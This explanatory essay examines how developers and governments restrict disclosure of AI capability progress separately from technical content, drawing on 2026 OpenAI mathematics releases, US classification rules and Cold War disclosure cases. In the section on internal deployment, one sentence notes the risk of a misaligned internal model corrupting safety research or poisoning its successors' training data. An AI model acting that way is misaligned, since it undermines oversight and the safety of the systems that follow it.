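# Restricting Disclosure of AI Capability Progress, as Distinct from Technical Content

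## What counts as capability progress, and how it differs from technical content

Restricting disclosure of AI capability progress means keeping outsiders from learning what an AI system can do, whereas the more familiar kind of AI secrecy keeps them from learning how to build one. A company can practice one without the other, for example by keeping its code and training methods secret while announcing what its newest model achieved.

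Suppose staff at a frontier developer, a company or state body that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, find that an unreleased model can do most of the developer's AI research. We can ask whether the developer may say so in public, whether it must tell anyone, and whether a government may forbid it to speak. The scenario is plausible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as relying more and more on their own best models for AI research. It also notes that Anthropic, a leading developer, has disclosed a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Disclosing that figure does not help outsiders build Mythos.

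Progress information covers what an AI system can do, or when it will be able to do it, but not how its developer built it. Technical content is information that helps someone build or copy the system: its weights (the numbers set during training that make up the finished model), code, training methods, data and design details. Much progress information concerns milestones, which are defined levels of capability, such as automating a given share of AI research. It takes only a sentence to report that a system has reached one.

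A rival who hears that someone has reached a milestone learns that the goal is achievable. This feasibility information contains no method, so it counts as capability progress rather than technical content, even if it proves very useful.

### The ladder of disclosure

A developer has many options between saying nothing and publishing everything. The table lists them for the example company, using invented figures.

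| Rung | What the company would disclose | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| A programme exists | "We are training models to automate AI research." | Progress |
| A milestone is expected by a date | "We expect a model to do most of our research by March." | Progress |
| The milestone has been reached | "A model now does most of our research." | Progress |
| The measured score | "It completes 80% of a fixed set of research tasks." | Progress, unless the score comes with details of how the model earned it |
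| The size of the lead | "The best public model completes 30%." | Progress |
| The general approach | "The gain came from reinforcement learning on week-long tasks." | Mixed |
| The method | The training recipe, data and code | Technical |
| The weights | The finished model, ready to copy | Technical |

The rungs are ordered roughly by how much each helps someone copy the system. The order does not reflect how much each rung matters to a government or a competitor, who may care a great deal about a date or a lead and very little about the name of a technique. A developer can also skip rungs. For example, some companies publish a model's weights but keep the training data private, so outsiders can run the model but not repeat its training.

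"Openness" therefore covers more than one thing. Daniel Kokotajlo used to picture it as a single spectrum from open weights and code to near-total secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he corrects that view. He came to treat public knowledge of what the latest systems can do and access to their weights as things a developer could grant or refuse independently.

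### Where the line blurs

A score is no longer plain progress information once it is published with the budget needed to reach it. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. It added that the tokens (the units of text a model produces) needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public prices of Sol, another of its models. Five weeks later, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that a newer internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI had set roughly 10,000 coordinating agents to work on several famous problems at once. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens, which the software developer Simon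 Willison priced at $15 million at Astra's public rates in his own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). He cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. About 130 billion of those tokens were used on the fluid problem itself, which comes to some $6.5 million at the same rates.

Neither announcement included a training recipe. But a reader who knows both budgets can make a fair guess at how much of each result came from the model and how much from running many copies of it for days, and so learns something about the approach.

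Naming the approach behind a result discloses more than announcing the result alone. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", meaning training by trial and reward, and letting the model compute for longer on each answer. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) collects reactions from the next few hours, when outsiders knew the named approach but still disagreed about the basic design. One commentator guessed that the system used several agents and, in Kellogg's summary, thought the advance lay in the verifier, the component that checks answers, with almost no reinforcement learning. An earlier take had attributed the advance entirely to reinforcement learning.

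Some figures that seem to be about capability also reveal strategy. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models score on public tests of research and software engineering, how far those models diverge from the public ones, and what share of internal computation they use. The test scores and the divergence fall in the middle of the ladder. The share of computation is harder to place because it helps outsiders estimate capability but could also let a competitor infer a company's research priorities. Details of a model's family could also reveal a new training run well before release. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a normalised or high-level summary and share the raw figures only with auditors and regulators.

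### An example: 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows a company climbing the ladder over four weeks and stopping partway.

OpenAI disclosed the model's existence on 8 September, along with the Navier–Stokes proof, and said that training had begun on 28 August. It called the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, its own public model, without a figure for the lead, as NDTV Profit reported. On 21 September it announced a milestone, writing in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, which it did not list. Some mathematicians objected that they could not check a claim without proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In general, when a developer announces a milestone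 without supporting evidence, outsiders must take its word for it.

The October release addressed the objection by including the outputs themselves. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and for many of the proofs it added versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The release also allowed a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported from the repository that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. If each family answers about one problem, the success rate is around 9%. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Readers could also check the work for errors, which a count of "more than 100" had not let them do. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws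 three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers over a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

OpenAI disclosed a little about its approach. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For most of these problems, then, the model didn't need a large group of agents like the 10,000 used in September. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. Complete reasoning records would have been closer to technical content, because a rival could train its own model on them.

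OpenAI's announcement contains nothing about the model's training method, data or design. The company also withheld the weights, the prompts and the model's name. It said it was working to release the model but gave no date.

The mathematicians on the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Scientists ask for such details so they can judge and repeat one another's work, so the ordinary norms of science put pressure on developers to disclose more about their methods. OpenAI partly followed this advice by giving an average figure for compute.

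### Progress that nobody announces

If OpenAI had posted 722 proofs under the names of its staff without mentioning a new model, mathematicians would still have concluded that a new model had produced them. A developer that uses a capability leaves evidence of it in its papers and products, and in how quickly they appear.

Spending and staffing can also reveal capability progress. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can take a developer's shift of computing power and people towards internal use as a sign of how fast it is automating its research. Hiring would presumably be a sign too. If a company stopped recruiting engineers while its output kept rising, competitors, suppliers and former employees would start to wonder whether AI was doing the work.

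News of capability progress also spreads by rumour. According to OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes effort, which Willison quotes, its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. They launched their own attempt and had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had made heavy use of AI models in nearly a year of work on related problems. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had resolved "a major open problem". Most of the detail had been lost by then, but OpenAI still acted on the rumour. A rule that covers only official statements would not stop news of progress from spreading through any of these channels.

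### Internal deployment and deployment lag

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, often before or without public release. A common definition covers only systems that the developer keeps for itself, but Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Under their definition, a model sold to the public counts if the company also lets it modify the code that trains its successor.

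Deployment lag is the time between when a developer first has a capability internally and when outsiders can observe it. Estimates are rough. In the 2025 AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announce a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He expected the leaders of the most advanced projects to wait longer.

The mathematics results of 2026 came out much faster. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it began training the model, and published the full batch of papers 39 days after training began. Release to users follows a separate schedule. The company showed Astra's results on 1 August, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the model's release to early September, so outsiders knew of the capability for about five weeks before they could try it. Anthropic likewise disclosed Mythos's test results and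 leap in cyber capability before releasing the model.

These cases involve capabilities that a company was eager to show, so they do not establish that the lag has shrunk to days. When a developer has reason to keep quiet, there is no announcement from which to measure the lag, so the longest lags are the least likely to be included in any estimate. Developers seem more likely to keep quiet about a model that speeds up their own research than about one that proves theorems.

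Economists have begun to build the delay into formal models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose internal capabilities become visible to each other only after a fixed lag. They also assume that a capability produces no profit or danger until the lag ends. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes the company in the opening example, whose unreleased model is already doing its research. Charnock and colleagues identify serious risks in this period before release, including a misaligned model that corrupts safety research or poisons its successors' training data.

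### The forms a restriction can take

Besides the developers, two government bodies regularly handle this kind of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the United States Commerce Department, tests AI models. The government renamed it in 2026, and its newer abbreviation is CAISSI. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies non-public versions of the filters that screen their models for misuse. Government testers found ways around these, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

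Four quite different arrangements can keep a fact about capability from the public.

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security, and it legally limits who may receive that information. Officials can classify the fact of an achievement separately from its details. They can also classify the measuring process, as in Executive Order 14409, which relies on classified benchmarking to decide which models count as having dangerous cyber capabilities.

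Under contractual confidentiality, an outside tester or an employee signs an agreement not to disclose what they learn, and the company can sue if they break it. The agreement binds only the people who signed it, and the company can waive it at any time. Charnock and colleagues recommend such agreements, or non-public reports to regulators, for compute figures that a developer cannot safely summarise.

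A halt on government publication stops an agency from releasing its own findings, as it has in the United States for CAISI's capability assessments since June 2026. This does not by itself make the findings legally secret, and it leaves the developer free to publish its own test results for the same model.

A company can keep quiet about its progress without any legal instrument. Kokotajlo expects this silence to be the default for the most advanced systems, because leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and officials who might shut them down. Of the four, silence is the easiest to end, because the company can decide to speak, and the hardest to detect, because there is no order or contract to find.

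## How classification rules separate the fact of an achievement from its details

Unlike companies that keep quiet, governments follow extensive rules when they classify information. Some of these rules address whether the fact that something exists or works should be secret, and separately, whether its details should be.

In the United States, most classification rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees classification. The main exception is nuclear weapons information. Other information starts out unclassified, but a statute makes nuclear weapons information Restricted Data, secret from the moment it is created, so officials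 decide only what to release.

### The test an official applies

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can do most of its developer's AI research. An official who wants to classify that finding has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The official must hold original classification authority, a written power to make information secret in the first place.
2. The government must own the information, have produced it or commissioned it, or otherwise control it. CAISI's finding qualifies. The developer's identical finding about its own model generally does not, though other laws may reach private firms.
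3. The information must belong to one of eight listed categories.
4. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

Two of the categories could cover AI progress. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the other is the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, projects and plans, where these relate to national security. A finding that a model can break into protected networks fits both, while a finding that it can prove theorems fits neither very well. Automated AI research is a harder case because it could lead to new weapons, but so could almost any improvement in computing. If an intelligence agency learned that a Chinese developer had automated AI research, officials could also use the category for intelligence sources and methods, because disclosing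 the news might reveal how the agency found out.

The damage must be to national defence or foreign relations. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. For the CAISI finding, an official might write that publication would lead a rival government to double its spending and so shorten the American lead. A general feeling that the news is sensitive would not be enough.

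The test of "damage to the national security" is looser in practice than it sounds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) criticises the phrase as vague and notes that the CIA often insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release.

The order also requires officials to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. It forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An agency therefore could not properly suppress a test result because it makes one American developer look better than another.

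Basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" also cannot be classified, though the order does not define basic research. If a government laboratory had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, this exclusion would surely cover the proof. It is less clear that the exclusion would cover the sentence "our model found this proof in four days", which describes what a system can do.

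Every classification decision must set a date or event that ends it. If the official cannot name one, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. Even 10 years is a long time for a fact about AI. A program first beat a top professional at the board game Go about ten years ago, and no military would care about that now. An agency head can release information early if the public interest outweighs the damage, but the order reserves this for exceptional cases and gives nobody a right to demand it in court. People whose requests for release fail can appeal to a government panel. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting there, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines.

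### What kind of secret a milestone is

A fact can pass this test and still be a poor candidate for secrecy. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, set out the practical questions in a manual that draws on decades of nuclear secrecy. One chapter, *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* (1993), advises checking whether adversaries already know the information and whether they could easily get it without spying. By that standard, classifying the existence of OpenAI's mathematics model would have been pointless after the company had posted 722 of the model's manuscripts.

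Another chapter, Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993), builds on a distinction that Louis Ridenour drew in 1945. A subjective secret is a decision, such as the time and place of an invasion, which an enemy can steal but cannot work out in a laboratory. An objective secret is a fact of nature, or a technique that exploits one, and competent people elsewhere can discover it. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that someone who thinks of a number can keep it secret forever by staying quiet, but that staying quiet about how much uranium-235 a bomb needs only forces other people to find out for themselves.

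An AI milestone does not fit neatly into either class. The first three columns of the table below follow Quist, and the last applies the same traits to a developer's statement, "we have reached milestone X".

| Trait | Subjective secret (an invasion date) | Objective secret (a critical mass) | "We have reached milestone X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few words | Usually long reports | A few words |
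| Who can understand it | Almost anyone | Specialists | Almost anyone |
| Can a rival find it independently? | No | Yes | A rival can find out that X is possible, but not that this developer has done it |
| Can the owner change it after a leak? | Yes | No | No |
| How long it lasts | Until the invasion | Until someone rediscovers it, perhaps years | Until release, or until the results give it away |

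The fact that a developer has reached an AI milestone is awkward for a security officer to protect. It is as easy to steal as an invasion date, but a general can change the date after a leak, while the developer cannot undo the achievement. A forecast such as "we expect to get there by March" is closer to a pure subjective secret, because the developer can change its plans.

Short secrets also spread easily by word of mouth. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993) estimates that the risk of a secret reaching an adversary through spies rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. The risk from careless talk among project staff seems to rise with the square of that number, because the number of possible conversations grows that fast. By these estimates, a developer that tells 400 employees instead of 200 doubles the risk from spies and quadruples the risk from careless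 talk.

Experts have disagreed about how long secrecy can last. Quist quotes a Defense Science Board task force that in 1970 doubted classified information would stay secure for five years and thought one year more realistic. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, cited submarine detection as a secret the country had kept for years, to its great benefit. But Bush's example was a technique, which takes many pages to describe. The task force's pessimism seems the better guide for the fact of an achievement, which can be stated in a sentence.

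### Weighing the harm against the benefit

The executive order requires only a finding of damage. Quist recommends also comparing the damage with the benefits of openness, as officials commonly did in practice. Quist's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* (1993) adapts criteria that the Department of Energy used for nuclear secrets.

The six risks are:

- helping other nations to develop new armaments
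- helping them to improve the armaments they have
- helping them to produce materials for armaments
- harming foreign relations, arms control talks or treaty obligations
- any other effect on national security, such as helping an adversary to assess or counter American capabilities
- weakening the credibility of the classification system, if staff see officials release important secrets for bad reasons

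There are eight benefits, six from the department and two that Quist added (general scientific progress and the catch-all at the end):

- faster progress in the programme itself
- savings on the cost of secrecy
- progress in science and technology generally
- technology that industry can put to commercial use
- better foreign relations or arms control
- public discussion and education
- a more credible classification system, since people guard secrets better when they believe in them
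- any other significant benefit to the country

Officials may count only damage to national security as a risk of disclosure, but the benefits they weigh against it include the general welfare. Quist adds a rule of thumb that information bearing on long-term strategic decisions is worth more to public debate than operational or technical detail. To decide whether companies should automate AI research, voters need to know roughly how close the companies are to doing it, but they don't need a training recipe. By this criterion, information about AI progress is worth much more to public debate than technical content.

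The first three risks run the other way, since a recipe helps a rival to build something more directly than a bare milestone does.

Quist also reports the prevailing view on how a country's position relative to its rivals should affect classification. Under this view, the United States should classify work to protect its lead if it is far ahead. If it is roughly level with a rival, it should leave the work open, because its own scientists progress faster when they can talk freely. This advice concerns scientific and technical information and applies poorly to milestones. American engineers can build on a published method but gain much less from hearing that a competitor scored 80% on a test, so the case for openness about progress has to rest mostly on public debate and oversight.

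The advice was never unanimous, even for technical work. Ridenour preferred what he called "security by achievement", which meant leaving science open and staying ahead by working faster. The Defense Department took a similar approach in 1971, when it adopted a policy of not classifying technology in fields where lead time was indispensable and the United States already led the world.

### The 15-scientist rule

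Quist knew of only one case in which officials put a number on how hard a fact must be to discover before it is worth classifying. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the atomic bomb. To decide what could go in, the project's leaders adopted a rule that they would release a fact if a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

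Quist reads this as a threshold of 15 scientist-years, and notes that it assumes the principles are already known, so the remaining work is straightforward. An example would be measuring how readily an element absorbs neutrons.

The rule suits technical content, since a training trick that 15 good engineers would find within a year is hardly worth guarding. It works poorly for milestones. However long a rival's scientists worked in the laboratory, they couldn't discover what another company's unreleased model scored last week, although one well-placed employee could tell them in a minute. They could show that the milestone is possible only by reaching it, which at the frontier takes far more than a college laboratory. Researcher time is also harder to define as a unit now that a developer can set 10,000 agents to work on a problem.

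### How guides split one subject into many lines

Officials rarely make these judgements from scratch. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, they made 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A derivative decision applies an earlier decision to a new document. Much of this work depends on classification guides, which list the facts about a programme item by item, with a classification level and duration for each.

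*Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the Department of Defense's current manual for writing classification guides. It directs officials to identify what gives the United States an advantage, and lists the "fact of interest" in a field and the "fact of possession" of a capability as possible answers, separate from performance, specifications and manufacturing methods. Officials must consider whether stating the performance attained would spur a foreign nation to a similar effort, and whether the country should instead publicise it as a show of force. The manual also lists completion dates, milestones, availability dates and test results among the items that may need protection.

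The manual forbids vague entries. If a fact could be classified at two different levels depending on what accompanies it, the guide needs a separate line for each level. Every classified item also needs a note explaining how staff may refer to it in unclassified settings, or stating that they may not.

An older handbook from the Department of Defense (1999) contains sample entries that show how fine the divisions can be:

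| Subject | Secret or Confidential | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The range actually achieved | The planned range |
| Altitude | The maximum | The statement "in excess of 50,000 feet" |
| Speed | The speed at which it can intercept a target | The word "supersonic" |
| Thermal resolution | The best the sensor can do | Any figure coarser than 0.25 degrees |
| First operational date | The date, until it arrives | The date, once it has passed |
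| Talks with a foreign country about apple orchards | The transcripts | The fact of the talks |

The entries for range could apply to AI almost unchanged. Disclosing an achieved range instead of a planned one shows a rival what the designers can do rather than what they hope to do. Similarly, AI developers talk freely about wanting to automate research, but whether they have done it is sensitive. The entries for altitude and speed show another technique, which is to release a rounded or qualitative version of a secret number.

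Whether the existence of a relationship is classified can also depend on the partner and on how specific the disclosure is. Under the 2025 manual, the fact of broad intelligence cooperation with formal allies is normally unclassified. The fact of cooperation with a named country outside those alliances is always classified while the cooperation continues, and so is the existence of a specific intelligence agreement.

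ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that in October 2026 the deputy secretary of the department, now also called the Department of War, blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and ordered a trial of AI tools. If the trial succeeds, the new system will become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions.

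### Refusing to answer, and adding up public facts

When the existence of something is secret, refusing to release a document about it can reveal that it exists. The Obama administration therefore allowed an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds requested records if the fact of their existence is itself classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the CIA's efforts to suppress the story, the agency declined to say whether it had any.

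Refusing to confirm or deny works only if the agency also does it when there is nothing to hide. Suppose a reporter asks CAISI about secret tests of ten models. If the agency writes "we have no such records" for nine of them and refuses to confirm or deny for the tenth, the reporter can infer that the tenth was secretly tested. Any policy of classifying progress only when the country is far ahead has the same problem, because outsiders who know the policy can read silence as a sign of a large lead.

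Quist describes a related practice among Energy Department staff, who do not confirm, deny or expand on what others publish about classified subjects, because a comment could lend credibility to a guess. AI researchers at frontier developers often see such guesses on social media. An employee who corrects one wrong rumour about an unreleased model can make the uncorrected ones more believable.

Officials can also classify a compilation of facts that are harmless individually but revealing together. The executive order allows this only if the combination shows a connection that the individual facts do not, and that connection itself passes the ordinary test for classification. The Department of Defense warns its officials not to classify a compilation merely because it is large.

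The rule would matter a lot for AI. A government file might contain a developer's electricity use, its hiring figures, the share of computing power it devotes to internal work, and its last three test scores. Together, these might establish that the company had automated its research, even if no single item would. Software can now make such inferences easily, and under the 2025 manual officials consider whether a capability is vulnerable to "data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Classifying the government's file would not stop an outside analyst from assembling the same facts from public sources.

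### Three decisions to disclose

The American government has often had to decide whether to disclose the fact of an achievement, its details, or both. In the three cases below, officials disclosed the fact and tried to keep the details secret.

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five months earlier, and a senator had already mentioned the new weapon on television, so keeping the project's existence secret would have protected little. The commission still guarded the physics, and that spring it made *Scientific American* cut an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and burn 3,000 copies already printed.

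Officials were more reluctant to admit success. The United States set off its first full-scale thermonuclear device in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. Sailors wrote home about what they had seen, and their letters reached the newspapers. On 16 November the commission conceded only that the tests had included experiments contributing to thermonuclear research. Truman spoke a little more openly in January 1953, but the government did not release film of the explosion until April 1954. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device, and fallout from a later American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, so the government could no longer hide the weapon's existence.

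The method stayed secret far longer. In 1979 the Department of Energy declassified a single sentence on how a thermonuclear bomb works, which said that radiation from a fission explosion can compress and ignite a separate component containing the fusion fuel. The sentence is a clear example of a "fact of" entry, since the department added that any elaboration would be classified.

The second case is photographic reconnaissance satellites, which the United States had flown since 1960. The Soviet Union knew about them, and in a 1972 treaty the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered the satellites without naming them. Official secrecy therefore hid the satellites more from the American public than from Moscow. President Carter officially acknowledged them on 1 October 1978 in a speech at the Kennedy Space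 Center, saying that they helped to monitor arms control agreements. He was negotiating a new treaty and needed the public and the Senate to believe that the United States could detect cheating.

Carter disclosed that the satellites existed and one of their uses, but very little else. The government did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, until 1992, or release the early photographs until 1995. The decision protected the details well but did less for its original purpose, since the Senate never approved the treaty.

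The third decision went worse politically. In August 1980 news reports described secret American work on stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. On 22 August Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the technology existed. He argued that after the leaks the government could no longer protect that fact and should instead protect the details, including the techniques, how well each worked, and the characteristics of particular aircraft, along with their costs and schedules.

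The news came ten weeks before an election. It was convenient for Carter, who had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and was being attacked by Ronald Reagan as weak on defence. Republicans accused the administration of trading a military secret for votes. At hearings on the leaks, members of a House Armed Services subcommittee criticised officials for confirming what the Soviet Union might otherwise have doubted.

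Brown's distinction still held. The F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. For most of a decade, the public knew that the United States could build stealth aircraft but had no official confirmation that it had a squadron of them.

These cases show that a government can publish the fact of an achievement and keep the details secret for years. They also suggest that officials often release the fact only after leaks or visible effects have made it hard to conceal, and that this timing invites suspicion about their motives. None of the cases shows that disclosure was harmless, because nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have done without it.

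### How China's rules compare

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024, lists secret matters in science and technology as one of seven kinds of state secret. Officials grade secrets at three levels, with secrecy ordinarily lasting at most 30, 20 and 10 years respectively.

China's secrecy rules differ most from the American order in what counts as harm. American officials must point to harm to defence or foreign relations. Under a 2015 regulation on scientific and technological secrecy, Chinese officials can classify a matter if its disclosure would reduce the country's international competitiveness in science and technology, so they could classify an AI milestone on purely industrial grounds.

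Much as Quist advises, the regulation rules out secrecy for matters that are already public at home or abroad, and for matters whose spread officials cannot effectively control. But the 2024 revision added a looser class of "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but would still cause some harm if they leaked. This lets officials restrict news of progress that would not qualify as a state secret.

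### What an AI guide would have to specify

A guide for AI progress would need a separate line for every fact that an official might want to treat differently. The table is a sketch of such a guide, using the techniques from the Defense Department's guides.

| Item | What the guide would have to settle | What could end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that an agency tests a developer's models | Whether staff may name the developer, or an unreleased model | Release of the model |
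| The goal | Whether a planned milestone is public, like a planned range | |
| The expected date | How precise a public forecast may be: a year, a quarter or a month | The date passes, or the developer drops the plan |
| Attainment by an American developer | Whether the bare sentence is secret, and at what level | The developer's own announcement |
| Attainment by a foreign developer | Whether the sentence reveals an intelligence source | The foreign developer's announcement |
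| The measured score | Whether staff may say "more than half" when the exact figure is secret | Release of the model |
| The lead over rivals | Whether to protect the estimate of the rival, the American figure or only the gap | A rival catches up |
| Tasks the model fails | Whether the failure exposes a weakness that an adversary could exploit | The developer fixes it |
| Computing power and cost | The point at which a budget reveals the method | Publication of the method |
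| Combinations | Which of the unclassified items above become secret together | The same event as for the fact they reveal |

Defining the milestone would be the hardest part. "Does most of the company's AI research" could refer to hours of work saved, the share of code written, or the number of experiments run without human help, and a model might pass on one measure a year before it passed on another. A guide that didn't specify the measure would leave each reader to guess, which the Defense Department's ban on vague entries is meant to prevent.

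A precise threshold creates a different problem, because the threshold itself may be secret. The Department of Defense's 1999 handbook warns that when a guide states the figure above which information becomes secret, that entry may need classifying. The government has already taken this approach to hacking ability in Executive Order 14409, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). If a guide did the same for automated research, employees without a security clearance could not look up the threshold they were supposed to stay below.

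## What a rival learns from the bare fact of success

The Defense Department's worry that news of a weapon's performance could spur other nations to match it also underlies the main argument for restricting news of AI progress, which has four steps:

1. Rivals are unsure whether some goal is achievable.
2. News that someone has achieved it removes their doubt.
3. With less doubt, they invest more and search more narrowly for a method.
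4. They therefore catch up sooner, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

None of these steps requires a leak of technical content, so a company could keep its weights and training methods completely secret and still lose ground to a rival that read a one-sentence news report of its success.

A panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson wrote in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". Once one country has proved that something is feasible, the panel wrote, other governments can confidently start work on it. Alexander DeVolpi and three co-authors had made the same point a year earlier in *Born Secret*, a book about the government's attempt to stop a magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. Quist quotes them in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*: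 "Remove the uncertainty about whether, and it is much easier to figure out how."

The Corson panel was arguing against broad secrecy, however. It went on to say that concealing the existence of American military technologies is usually impractical. Its example was the atomic bomb, whose radioactivity revealed its basic character to any trained physicist as soon as the United States used it. So the panel accepted that feasibility information is valuable but doubted that a government could withhold it for long. That doubt applies less to AI, at least for a while, because a developer can run a model inside its own data centres for months, whereas armies have to test and deploy their weapons.

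### Which kinds of help come from progress information

Quist lists ten ways in which disclosure can help an adversary. Half of them involve technical content: the principle behind an achievement, the problems that aren't obvious in advance, the methods that solved them, the key operating settings and the detailed know-how. The other five could come from progress information alone:

- A rival may learn that a field is worth entering. Officials sometimes classify even their interest in a subject for this reason.
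- A rival may learn what can be achieved. Quist's example is the fact that an atomic bomb will work.
- A rival may learn where a country is weak. A Navy scientist told the Senate in 1945 that secrecy keeps the enemy from finding out what you know, and also what you don't know. A list of research tasks that a model still fails would be a modern example.
- A rival may learn where a country is strong, and infer that the field offers an advantage.
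- A rival may be able to confirm results of its own, and then proceed faster because it trusts them.

Confirmation is probably the most relevant of these to frontier developers, since they run similar experiments. Suppose a company sees a promising gain in a small training run but isn't sure it will persist at a hundred times the cost. A competitor's announcement of a large gain on the same kind of task could remove that doubt.

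Quist also gives a figure for what a rival saves by learning more than the bare fact of success. The United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead for use against hardened structures. By one estimate, an adversary who knew the successful technical approach could have developed one for about $2 million. That saving depends on knowing the approach, not just that such a warhead exists. Quist gives no comparable figure for a rival who knows only that it can be built.

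### When the news changes a decision

A simple model shows when the bare fact matters. Suppose a rival would gain 100 from reaching a milestone, and an attempt costs 30. The rival should make the attempt if

probability of success × payoff > cost

which here means a probability above 0.3.

A rival that puts its probability of success at 0.2 expects a payoff of 20, less than the cost, and stays out. Then a competitor credibly announces that it has reached the milestone. The rival raises its estimate to 0.95, allowing for the chance that it fails where the competitor succeeded. It now expects a payoff of 95 and goes ahead.

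A second rival started with a probability of 0.9. It expected a payoff of 90, so it was already working on the problem when it heard the news. Its estimate also rises to 0.95, but its decision stays the same.

The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much rivals doubted beforehand that the goal was achievable. If they were already convinced, the leader gains almost nothing by staying quiet. Because budgets can rise by small amounts, a convinced rival might still spend a little more after the news, but the effect should be much smaller than for a doubtful one.

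If an attempt costs 5 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 0.05, and even a very sceptical rival should already be trying. Secrecy about feasibility is therefore most useful for projects that are expensive and that most people expect to fail.

Quist's distinction between revolutionary and evolutionary advances fits this model. Rivals are less likely to find a revolutionary advance independently, so controls can preserve the resulting lead for longer. In a mature technology, where leads come from many small improvements, rivals improve as well, and controls help only briefly. An AI model that scores a few points higher on a familiar test is an evolutionary advance, and hardly anyone would have doubted that it was possible.

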